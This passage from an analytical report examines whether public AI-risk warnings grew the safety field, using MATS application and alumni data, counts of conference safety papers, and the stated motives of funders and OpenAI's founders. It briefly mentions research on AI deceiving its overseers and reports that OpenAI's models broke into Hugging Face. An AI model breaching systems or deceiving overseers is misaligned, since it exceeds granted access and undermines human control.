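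The rise in 2026 came too early to be a response to "Pacing the Frontier" or to Coxon's resignation, since MATS had its final count by May. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 may have contributed. That year MATS also replaced separate reviews by each research group with one central application, which may have made applying easier. According to MATS, applications for winter 2027 closed on September 6, a day before the earliest reported date of Coxon's post. MATS has not yet chosen the first cohort that could show an effect of the resignation.

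Transformer reported a much larger increase, roughly 20-fold in three years. That would match the cohort counts only if about 70 people applied in late 2022. Adding up cohorts would also overstate interest, because many people apply more than once. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26 percent, had applied before.

Places have grown much more slowly than applications. MATS took 60 fellows in summer 2023 and 120 in summer 2026, but the share of applicants it accepted fell from 13 percent to a little over 5 percent. It has added an autumn cohort to make room for more (MATS, 2026). The larger pool doesn't seem to have produced better fellows. In its review of selection, MATS (2026) found that mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for the four cohorts before summer 2026. Applicants' answers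 on their forms explained at most a quarter of the differences in those ratings, so MATS is probably turning away many people who would have done equally well.

### Where the fellows went

Most MATS alumni seem to stay in the field. In its recruitment notice for the winter 2025–26 cohort, MATS reported that 80 percent of alumni who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Its latest figure is 75 percent of those who finished before 2026. The small drop may only mean that recent graduates are still looking for work.

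These figures come from the program itself, and the early ones rested on limited evidence. MATS reported that 72 alumni of its first four programs answered a 2024 survey, a response rate of 46 percent, and that 78 percent of respondents were working on alignment. That figure includes the 29 percent who were doing independent research, which is often less secure than a job. If none of the alumni who didn't respond were working on alignment, the true share would have been 36 percent. It was probably well above that, but people with good news are more likely to reply. MATS gave the same warning about a 2025 survey with 123 respondents.

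MATS reported that three alumni in the 2024 survey described their work as making AI more capable. Two of them were at Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Someone who manually checked the careers of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowship programs also found about 80 percent in AI safety. Around 30 people, or 4.5 percent, were at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. The checker worked quickly and without a formal definition of safety work.

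MATS reported in January 2026 that its alumni had started more than 30 organizations or research teams, including Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex. The 2025 count lists the first two as founded in 2023 and Simplex in 2024, so all three are among the groups founded in the year of the pause letter or later. But their founders had first trained in a program that Open Philanthropy began funding in 2019, so the 2023 warnings alone don't explain the founding dates.

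MATS's figures also suggest that the 2025 count is too low. The program placed more than 200 alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Britain's institute, the research organization RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo and other employers. The technical list omits RAND and has 195 FTEs at the other seven named employers, which surely employ many safety researchers who never attended MATS.

### More applicants than jobs

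Fellowships like MATS now train more people than the field can easily employ. An April 2026 estimate put completions of technical research programs that year at 2,000 to 2,500, more than three times the technical workforce in the 2025 count. The number of individuals is lower because some people complete two programs. In the check of nine programs, about a fifth of alumni had done another one. Even so, many of the programs accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants.

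Employers also receive many applications. One organization received 670 for a single job running special projects. Yet posts stay open for months, because most applicants are at an early stage and there are too few experienced researchers to supervise them. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), a survey of 38 leaders of safety organizations, found that they had trouble hiring chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and Europeans who knew the field.

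Experienced people from other professions don't get into AI safety easily either. In 2026, interviewers spoke to 18 professionals who were trying to move into the field and had 15 years of experience on average. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Several employers admitted they had difficulty judging qualifications from outside the field. The interviewers found the professionals partly through an earlier article on the subject, so the sample leans toward those who had struggled.

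Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety research was a "super, super hot topic" among students and that academia was "not hurting for students."

A public warning can therefore make people want to join the field and still add few researchers. In 2015 a shortage of money and willing researchers held the field back. By 2026 thousands of people were willing and a funder was trying to spend $1 billion, but an organization with three senior researchers could still supervise only a limited number of beginners. If supervision remains the bottleneck, people who apply after the 2026 warnings will mostly compete for existing places.

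### Company pay and company teams

Senior people are also the ones AI companies can most easily hire away. Berger wrote that some people Coefficient Giving tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a big AI company, and think that work is about as useful as making grants. His organization doesn't intend to match such offers, though it was considering higher pay. Universities pay even less. The average stipend for a computer science PhD student is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer, a news site that gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

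Even the largest funder loses people this way. Three of its longest-serving researchers on AI strategy left in 2025. One was Joe Carlsmith, who joined in 2019 and led its research on how much was at stake in advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that he would help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude, and the document that sets out how it should behave. Whether his move was a loss to AI safety research depends on how much one thinks safety staff can achieve inside a company.

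In the 2025 count, the safety teams of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have 90 technical FTEs, about 15 percent of the total. The MATS figures suggest this is too low. OpenAI's 15 is also lower than one would expect, since its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, had about 20 members in 2023. Leike and Sutskever, who led that team, left in May 2024. A company can build up a safety team in a year and let it shrink just as fast, so these jobs are less durable than the money spent on them might suggest.

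Company researchers have better access to the most advanced models, but they can't always publish what they find. Transformer reported that DeepMind and OpenAI became stricter about publication from around 2022. An anonymous former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff checked drafts for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided some projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. This account gives only the former employee's side. If it is accurate, ten researchers at a company may add less to public knowledge than ten at a non-profit, even though a headcount counts them equally.

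### The call to leave

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio asked company researchers to consider leaving for groups with no shareholders, which he said lacked "time, and people like you." *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argued that the companies' safety work wasn't slowing a dangerous race and sometimes conflicted with releasing the next model. Bengio acknowledged that staff had real reasons to stay, including better information and resources.

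One such group is LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, so he would benefit from any recruits. It had about 10 FTEs in the 2025 count. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, so it will probably be hiring for some time.

By early December, no prominent researcher was known to have left a company because of Bengio's appeal. Two months is little time to resign, find a post and announce it, and people who leave quietly don't appear in any record. Still, far more people have signed warnings than are known to have quit. "Pacing the Frontier" had more than 1,300 signatures by September, according to Fortune (2026).

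The best-documented recent move came before the appeal. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, and explained why on September 11 in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He had planned to write about his decision at some point, but Coxon's resignation that week led him to do it sooner.

Other departures that year brought warnings but no obvious gain for safety research. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned in February, had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic lost an experienced safety researcher, and Sharma didn't announce a new safety post.

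Benton did safety research at Anthropic and will help assess AI companies from outside at METR. His move will increase the number of people who can examine a company's models without working for it, but not the headcount of the whole field. None of the published counts tracks these outside assessors separately.

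## Counting safety papers

Headcounts of safety organizations miss professors who take up safety research without changing jobs, but counts of published papers can include them. Paper counts have also grown much faster. At three leading machine-learning conferences, safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, with the sharpest jump between 2023 and 2024. Most of the recent papers have no visible connection to the field's organizations and donors. But totals for similar periods range from a few hundred papers to tens of thousands, depending on the definition of safety.

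### What grew after 2015

Juric, Sandic and Brcic of the University of Zagreb made one of the early counts in *AI safety* (2020). They searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, for phrases such as "adversarial examples" and "reward hacking," adjusting their searches until about 90 percent of the results they sampled were relevant. In papers from 1985 to 2019, they found a significant increase since 2015, the year of FLI's open letter.

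The topics that grew make the letter a less likely cause. Interpretability, which tries to explain how an AI system reaches its outputs, contributed the most growth. Juric and colleagues thought the bigger topics were growing mainly because of near-term uses of AI in areas such as transport, medicine and robotics. Two topics closer to the warnings of Bostrom and Musk stayed small: reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and interruptibility, which concerns whether people can safely stop a system. The letter may still have had an effect, since it also asked for work on reliability, but companies putting AI into cars and hospitals needed that work anyway.

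The searches were also loose, since any paper that contained both "AI" and "explainable" could count. *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most technical safety articles of any journal, and 929 papers listed fuzzy systems, an older technique for reasoning with vague categories, as a keyword.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, found a similar pattern. They searched for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe," "robust" or "align," and narrowed 2,783 results to 383, most of them peer-reviewed. Output had grown since 2016, which they assumed was partly due to the spread of deep learning. The largest group of papers dealt with errors caused by noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behavior, including whether an AI agent would let people correct it. They favor a broad definition of safety that includes work by researchers who don't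 worry about extinction, and a search for "robust" was bound to find many of those papers.

A much stricter count, the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, covers research on transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. Its compilers left out any paper that researchers would probably have written without concern about such AI. They were trying to isolate the work that this concern produced, which is close to what we need to know to judge the warnings' effect. They found about 360 formal publications by safety organizations from 2016 to 2020. Even with other institutions included, they found only 92 technical papers for 2019 and 82 for 2020.

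Judging motives is difficult, though. One reader complained that the database included a paper by the researcher Dan Hendrycks and co-authors at DeepMind, but not another he had led that year, which had four times as many citations. One of the compilers replied that Hendrycks's papers were borderline and would probably drop out at the next review. The reader also thought that judging motives favored researchers at well-known safety organizations, because their employer's name made their motives look clear.

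### Georgetown's broad count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, covers far more research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, about 2 percent of all AI research. Annual output grew 312 percent over the period. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, put the total for 2017 to 2022 at about 30,000, also about 2 percent of AI research.

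ETO defines safety research as work to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. The definition covers explainability, bias, robustness to bad data, and training for the people who use AI. A study of whether a credit-scoring program discriminates against some applicants would count. Research agendas usually don't count, so the list of research topics attached to the 2015 letter would probably not have counted either.

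To apply this definition to millions of articles, ETO's staff labeled a sample by hand. They then wrote simple rules that predicted those labels, kept the rules that were right at least 74 percent of the time, and used them to train a classifier. Some rules could use an article's year of publication. If the classifier learned to treat recent articles as more likely to be about safety, it would have exaggerated the growth.

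Much of the growth also came from AI research growing as a whole. Total AI research output more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. The number of safety articles roughly quadrupled over the same years, so their share of AI research about doubled at most.

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* extends the data to 2024. Authors at American organizations contributed to 11,829 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, or 21 percent of all safety articles, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO also reports that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine made up roughly 10 percent of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Safety articles would then make up a little under 3 percent of AI research, though both totals come from rounded percentages.

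Safety publishing grew fastest outside the countries where most of the field's donors and organizations are. ETO found that the number of safety articles published each year rose 66 percent in the United States between 2019 and 2024, while it more than quadrupled in China and rose nearly 16-fold in India. Carnegie Mellon University published the most safety articles, followed by Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts and appliances, contributed to 93 articles. Few of these authors are likely to have started working on safety because of a fellowship in California or an open letter about superintelligence.

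### Three conferences since 2019

A 2026 count used a narrower definition and a much more selective set of papers. It covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety (mainly of the most advanced AI), reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities.

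| Conference year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) found nearly the same curve at ten conferences, including these three. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of accepted papers) to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). In 2025 they outnumbered papers on AI ethics.

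The two counts came from people with very different sympathies. Silva argues that safety research neglects harm to Black communities, while BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, gave a grant to support the three-conference count. Their agreement makes it unlikely that either side biased the result. But it confirms the result less strongly than it seems to, because the counts share many of the same papers, use almost identical categories, and both relied on DeepSeek's models.

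Silva also checked the labels with a model from another developer. The two models' labels matched on 98 percent of papers for whether a paper was about safety or ethics at all, and on 85 percent for whether safety or ethics was one of its main goals. The second label matters because Silva used it to remove almost a third of the papers first labeled as safety.

### Separating safety's growth from the conferences' growth

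*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. One of the five didn't meet in 2014, which slightly exaggerates the increase. Even a topic whose share of the papers stayed the same would have had roughly ten times as many in 2024.

To allow for this, one can split the growth in safety papers into two factors:

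growth in safety papers = growth in accepted papers × growth in safety's share

The three conferences accepted 101 safety papers in 2023 and 370 in 2024, a 3.7-fold increase. Total accepted papers rose 1.35-fold, from 6,619 to 8,905, so safety's share rose 2.7-fold, from 1.5 to 4.2 percent.

If safety had kept its 2023 share of conference papers, there would have been about 136 safety papers in 2024. The conferences' growth therefore explains about 35 of the 269 additional safety papers, and safety's larger share explains the other 234. Silva's figures for the same two years split in almost the same way.

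The share rose unusually steeply that year. It had risen about 1.6-fold the year before, and it rose 1.5-fold the year after. The timing fits the warnings of 2023, since research projects take months and conferences choose their papers months before they meet. Someone who changed direction after the pause letter would typically have published in 2024. But so would someone who changed direction after trying ChatGPT, which came out less than four months before the letter and gave researchers a new kind of system to study.

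### Why safety's share is 2 percent or 8 percent

ETO's 2 percent is an average for 2018 to 2023, before the big jump, while the conferences' 8 percent is for 2026 alone. From 2019 to 2023, safety papers made up 0.9 percent of the total at the three conferences, less than half of ETO's figure. ETO's broader definition therefore gives the higher share for similar years.

The two counts also compare safety with different bodies of research. ETO divides by all English-language AI articles. A tenth of those deal with medicine, and their authors mostly have little reason to study runaway AI. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS attract many of the people who build and study the most advanced models, so their 8 percent shouldn't be applied to AI research in general.

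Two counts can have similar totals even when they define safety very differently. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the papers of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 for safety and ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. They found 2,874 papers purely about safety, or 2.8 percent of the 102,329 they collected. Silva's total for the same years was 2,182, or 3.1 percent.

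Those figures mostly describe different papers, so they confirm each other less than they seem to. Silva compared the two sets of labels for papers that appear in both collections. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva's method classed only 27 percent that way. It classed 31 percent as reliability research, 32 percent as general machine learning, and most of the rest as ethics. Some of the general papers used safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems.

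### What the papers are about

Silva and the compilers of the three-conference count also sorted safety papers by main topic.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness (withstanding deliberately misleading inputs) | 298 | 127 |
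| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks people can't easily check) | 164 | 113 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations (theory of how rational agents reason) | 27 | 37 |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 21 |
| Control (limiting harm from AI that resists oversight) | 9 | 2 |
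| Biological risks | 3 | 1 |
| Other topics | 113 | 151 |
| Total | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Few papers deal directly with the catastrophes in the public warnings. Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risks together account for 101 papers at the three conferences, about 4 percent of the total, and 28 in Silva's data, or 1.3 percent. Research on other topics can help with the same dangers. For example, interpretability might one day expose a deceptive model. But companies also want to understand their models and stop them from embarrassing customers, so a paper on either subject doesn't show that its writers fear losing control of AI.

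The mix of topics also changed. Work on understanding models fell from 56 percent of Silva's safety papers in 2020 to 33 percent in 2025, while work on attacking, testing or constraining them rose from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations, the kind of theory that MIRI worked on, is the most theoretical part of the field, and the one whose researchers had worried about superintelligence the longest. It gained almost nothing from the boom at these conferences, going from about 6 papers in 2020 to about 8 in 2025. Its share fell from nearly 18 percent to less than 1 percent only because everything else grew.

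### Who writes them

The three-conference count searched the affiliations and acknowledgments in safety papers for a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text was available had a connection to at least one of them. In 2019, 5 of 9 safety papers had such a connection. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16 percent.

The starting share is fragile because it is based on only nine papers, but the change in counts is clear. The number of papers with a known connection rose from 5 to 150. The number without one rose from 4 to 804, accounting for about 85 percent of the increase. The search probably missed around a tenth of the affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17 or 18 percent. The search would also miss any organization or funder that wasn't on the list.

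MATS led the most papers (48), followed by Mila (46), the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded, and Google DeepMind (42). Mila's count is generous because it includes some papers that its members only co-authored or mentored. AI companies look much more important if a paper counts for every organization with a co-author on it. Google DeepMind then has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

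Acknowledgments also give some idea of which funders supported the work. Authors credited Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and FLI in 8. Most of FLI's 2015 grants had ended by 2019, so these figures can't measure that program, but they suggest that FLI's later grants paid for very little of the growth at these conferences. Open Philanthropy's 120 papers are only about 5 percent of the total, but its real contribution is probably larger, because a researcher who trained at MATS might thank MATS without thanking the foundation that paid for it.

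### Ordinary research or a wider label

Safety may have become an ordinary research subject, which could explain all the papers from outside the field. The 2015 letter's signatories wanted mainstream AI researchers to take it up, and a professor who does so on a university salary needs no grant from a safety donor. If public warnings made the subject respectable, their main effect could be papers that don't appear in any donor's records.

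Some people in the field have long argued that ordinary academic work is valuable for safety. According to *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, at least some work on current systems will probably help make far more capable ones safe, even if the techniques don't transfer directly. The post also considers the objection that most of these academics aren't trying to do that.

The safety label may also have come to cover work that people would have done anyway. Under Silva's rules, a paper on fooling an image-recognition system usually counts as reliability research, while a paper on fooling a chatbot counts as safety research. Someone who attacked image systems in 2021 and chatbots in 2024 would be counted as a new safety researcher, though only the target had changed. Many researchers had reason to make that switch once chatbots became the most important AI products.

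Each count applied a single definition to every year, so looser standards can't explain the growth. Fashionable wording could explain some of it, because the models read only titles and abstracts, where authors can easily add a sentence about safety. But Silva found that safety became more central to the papers as their number grew, which is hard to explain if authors were only adding a sentence.

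The change is probably a mixture of new interest and old work on new systems, and paper counts alone can't show the proportions. A better test would be to check what researchers who wrote safety papers in 2024 had published in 2021. If they had mostly worked on robustness before, the warnings moved fewer people than the totals suggest.

The total number of authors also overstates how many researchers are committed to the field. Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 authors in their collection of safety and ethics papers, but only 22 percent had written more than one of the papers. Some of the others were newcomers who hadn't yet had time to write a second.

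### What paper counts miss

Safety researchers publish many of their ideas outside journals and conferences. In the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, the number of technical papers from safety organizations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. When the compilers included blog posts and other web pages, the total rose from 125 to 161 over the same period. But a blog post usually represents less work than a paper, and the compilers covered blogs haphazardly. MIRI had also stopped publishing most of its research by default, so it could have done a full year of research and added almost nothing to the count.

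Work inside companies is harder still to find. ETO's *Documentation* warns that companies and armed forces may never write up some of their research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted that technology companies would say they build safety into their other work. In *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 published papers on generative AI, or about 12 percent. They also pointed to evidence that companies increasingly keep their findings internal. If that continues, companies could do more safety research while publishing less.

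Counts also give a weak paper the same weight as an important one. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of almost 4,000 papers, built with Anthropic's Claude models, and concludes that most were not substantive. It argues that many academics write papers to advance their careers and choose problems because they are interesting. The writer, a former financial trader, had spent about a month learning the field, so this isn't an expert judgment. In Silva's data, 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated measurements, while only about 1 percent studied people and 0.8 percent examined AI systems in actual use. Papers that rely on automated measurements can be good science, but they don't show whether a method protects anyone outside a laboratory.

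Publication delays also make it harder to link papers to events. The decision theory paper "Cheating Death in Damascus" had been available since at least 2017, but the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* dated it to 2020, when a journal published it. A chart by publication year would place it at least three years late. The 2026 conference papers were written too early to reflect "Pacing the Frontier" or Coxon's resignation. Anyone who took up safety research because of either event would probably appear in conference programs from 2027 onward.

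## What funders and founders say moved them

Grant totals, headcounts and paper counts show when AI safety grew, but not why people funded it or worked on it. Some of the people who made the biggest decisions explained their reasons in writing. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when it took up the cause, gave most of the credit to the reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, although he had been hearing and debating the arguments in private since 2007. Alexander Berger, who runs the organization today, attributed its increase in giving in 2025 to better AI models. OpenAI's founders shared the fears behind the first wave of warnings and responded by building AI themselves.

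Emails that people wrote while making a decision are better evidence of their motives than testimony they give ten years later, when they know how things turned out and may have a reputation or a legal case to protect. Most of the explanations fall somewhere in between, because their writers published them within a year or two of the decision and wanted readers to approve.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

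Karnofsky heard the case for worrying about AI in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from people in the circle that later became effective altruism. They told him about MIRI. He found the subject fascinating, but hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's arguments, and he took the experts' silence as a sign that they knew of strong objections. He gave this account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* in September 2016.

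The private discussions went on for years. GiveWell spoke in 2011 with MIRI's staff and with Tallinn, a major MIRI donor, according to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of MIRI. His main technical objection was that a powerful AI might be a tool that works out an answer and shows it to a person, rather than an agent that acts on the world to reach a goal. He guessed that computer scientists ignored MIRI because they had noticed this possibility too.

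He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. They mostly seemed uninterested in MIRI's questions or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't seem to have concrete reasons to dismiss the questions. His team began a brief investigation in January 2014, four months before the op-ed by Hawking and his co-authors. That June he wrote that the lack of activity was probably a mistake, and that if so he hoped to make AI a priority.

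Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it was published and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it because its arguments were so close to MIRI's. Instead, public figures praised the book, Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem, and Karnofsky found the critics' objections weak. None of the AI researchers he read used his own argument about tools. He called this "the most dramatic update" in his thinking on the question.

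Fame mattered here because it drew the experts out. An invented example makes the logic clearer. Suppose Karnofsky had put the chance that experts had strong unspoken objections at 80 percent. Suppose also that a famous book would escape a convincing rebuttal 20 percent of the time if such objections existed, and 80 percent of the time if they didn't. When no convincing rebuttal came, Bayes's rule would lower his 80 percent to 50:

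(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

If a conference of experts then also failed to produce one, the same calculation would lower it to 20 percent. That second step assumes the conference was an independent test. It was only partly independent, because people already in the safety field had helped organize it and experts who thought the subject silly were less likely to attend.

Karnofsky listed other influences. He had learned more about deep learning and about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and this made him think agents might be easier to build than tools. He had also come to think better of MIRI and effective altruism. His social circle was changing too, and he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, formerly of FHI. He considered this a relatively minor factor, though people find it hard to judge such influence on themselves.

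His account supports a modest claim about the first wave's influence. The public reaction to the book moved him more than anything else he could name, but he had started investigating before it began. He might have reached the same view a year or two later without it.

### What Open Philanthropy wrote in 2015

Two of the organization's own updates, from March and September 2015, give a check on Karnofsky's memory.

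| Influence | Open Philanthropy in 2015 | Karnofsky in September 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of private argument | Had made the staff "broadly familiar" with the case | Had left him skeptical in 2012 |
| *Superintelligence* and its reception | A source of arguments to put to computer scientists | "The most dramatic update" |
| Puerto Rico conference | "A major update" | "Another major update" |
| Open letter | Fairly clear evidence that many experts saw real risks | Not a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments |
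| Musk's gift | Perhaps enough to leave little worth funding | The same worry |

The letter and the conference look more important in the documents from the time. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy explained its change of view by pointing to the letter and then to Musk's gift, and mentioned the book only as an example of the arguments it was investigating. The two accounts are compatible because they explain different things. By 2016 Karnofsky was describing how he had come to believe in the danger, whereas in March 2015 his staff were explaining why they had put it on a list of priorities. The letter helped more with the second decision. A computer scientist could sign such a mild letter without believing that a superintelligent machine might kill everyone, and a funder could still see from the signature that respectable researchers wanted to do the work.

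Musk's $10 million gift nearly discouraged Open Philanthropy from funding the same field, which had spent $1.75 million in 2014. Open Philanthropy looks for neglected causes, and its one remaining concern after the conference was "crowdedness," according to GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015). Working with FLI on the grants competition convinced the staff that good projects still lacked money. By September the number of projects was growing so fast that they were considering hiring a specialist, and they had contracted Daniel Dewey to survey the field.

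This attention took some time away from preventing pandemics. The staff concluded that they had spent too much time on the FLI grant and should have made more progress on hiring someone for biosecurity, which had been their top priority in March.

Karnofsky made the full case for the cause in May 2016. He thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would transform society as much as the industrial revolution within 20 years, and that researchers could already do useful work on the dangers. Part of the argument for another donor to step in was that Musk, the best-known donor of the first wave, had turned to building AI. Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Musk was now putting his time and significant funding into OpenAI, and that he knew of no other private funder on that scale.

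Karnofsky had also come to see public warnings as a hazard. He believed that efforts to draw attention to the subject had already led to inaccurate coverage, which could prompt premature regulation and make AI researchers hostile to any talk of risk. Although the public reaction had helped persuade him, he wanted less of that kind of publicity.

### Better models and the increase of 2025

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was already convinced that AI could be dangerous. Berger said the organization more than tripled its technical grants that year because more capable models had made it easier to do useful experiments. A researcher studying how an AI system might deceive its overseers, for example, needs a system capable of trying. The field had lacked promising lines of research in earlier years, but Coefficient Giving judged that by early 2025 it was short of money and people instead.

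The timing supports Berger's account, since the increase began between the second and third waves of warnings. But better models weren't the only reason. Berger acknowledged that technical grantmaking had started slowly, so some of the increase was catching up, and the staff had changed their approval process to move faster. He raised the delays himself, though a chief executive may prefer to talk about new opportunities.

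Berger changed his own mind without being prompted by a famous letter. He had spent most of his career there on global health and American policy, and at first he doubted that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. For several years he half expected AI progress to slow, but it didn't, and he came to regard fast progress as the default. He added in a footnote that extrapolating from recent trends is also how investors create bubbles.

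When Smith interviewed him in late August 2026, Berger said the early grants "look quite prescient." He had a good example in Redwood Research, which his organization had helped to start. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to analyze the breach. Still, a funder looking back will think first of the grants that turned out well, so reviewing everything Open Philanthropy supported in 2016, including the projects that led nowhere, would be a fairer test of its foresight.

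Berger also recalled that the original case rested on a low probability of an enormous outcome. Karnofsky's estimate from the time, at least 10 percent in 2016, confirms this.

If Berger is right about 2025, progress in AI led to both the funding and the warnings, since the same models that made experiments possible also alarmed the people who signed the warnings. The first wave of warnings may still deserve some indirect credit, because it helped bring in a funder that had a staff, a list of grantees and a decade of experience by the time the experiments became worth doing.

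### The emails behind OpenAI

On May 25, 2015, more than four months after the Puerto Rico conference, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk. He had been wondering whether people could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not." In that case, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI," run through a non-profit that would own the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied two hours later that it was worth a conversation. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their correspondence, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts.

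In June, Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement." He proposed a governing board of five: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, himself and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune already funded Open Philanthropy. Altman also mentioned a "regulation letter," apparently a public statement calling for limits on AI. He wanted to hold it until the new lab was under way, when he expected more people to support it. Musk agreed to everything. The plan put the lab before the public warning, the reverse of the usual account.

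By November Altman was planning bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk's main concern was scale. He wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless compared with the budgets of Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever other donors didn't.

The founders wrote their launch statement to recruit people. Three days before its release, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." The opening paragraphs they exchanged that day stressed benefits for humanity, wide access to the technology and freedom from investors. Neither man's draft mentioned danger. The statement that OpenAI (2015) published on December 11 did include a warning about how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly." Nonprofit Quarterly (2015)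 also connected the new lab to AI's dangers, introducing it by recalling Musk's remark about the biggest existential threat.

The word "safely" has since disappeared from OpenAI's launch statement. On launch day, Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reprinted a sentence in which the founders wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely." MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. OpenAI's website now has only "as possible." Open Philanthropy quoted the shorter version in March 2017, so the wording had probably changed by then. The edit may have been stylistic, but it is a good reason to read the founders' promises in copies from the time.

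Rivalry with DeepMind, which Google owned, soon became the main subject of the correspondence. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would lose unless it hired the best people in the world. He told Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, to raise its offers. OpenAI had originally offered its founding staff $175,000 a year, and added $100,000 the day after the launch. According to Brockman, Facebook's AI lab had made one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI's recruits also got stock and talented colleagues, but some clearly gave up money to join a lab that promised to put humanity first, so fear of AI had moved talent into developing it.

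Musk gave a simpler explanation in court in April 2026. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" he testified, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Page, a co-founder of Google, had supposedly said it would be fine if AI wiped out humanity as long as the AI survived, and accused Musk of favoring his own species. Fortune (2026) also reported that Musk traced OpenAI's whole history to that insult.

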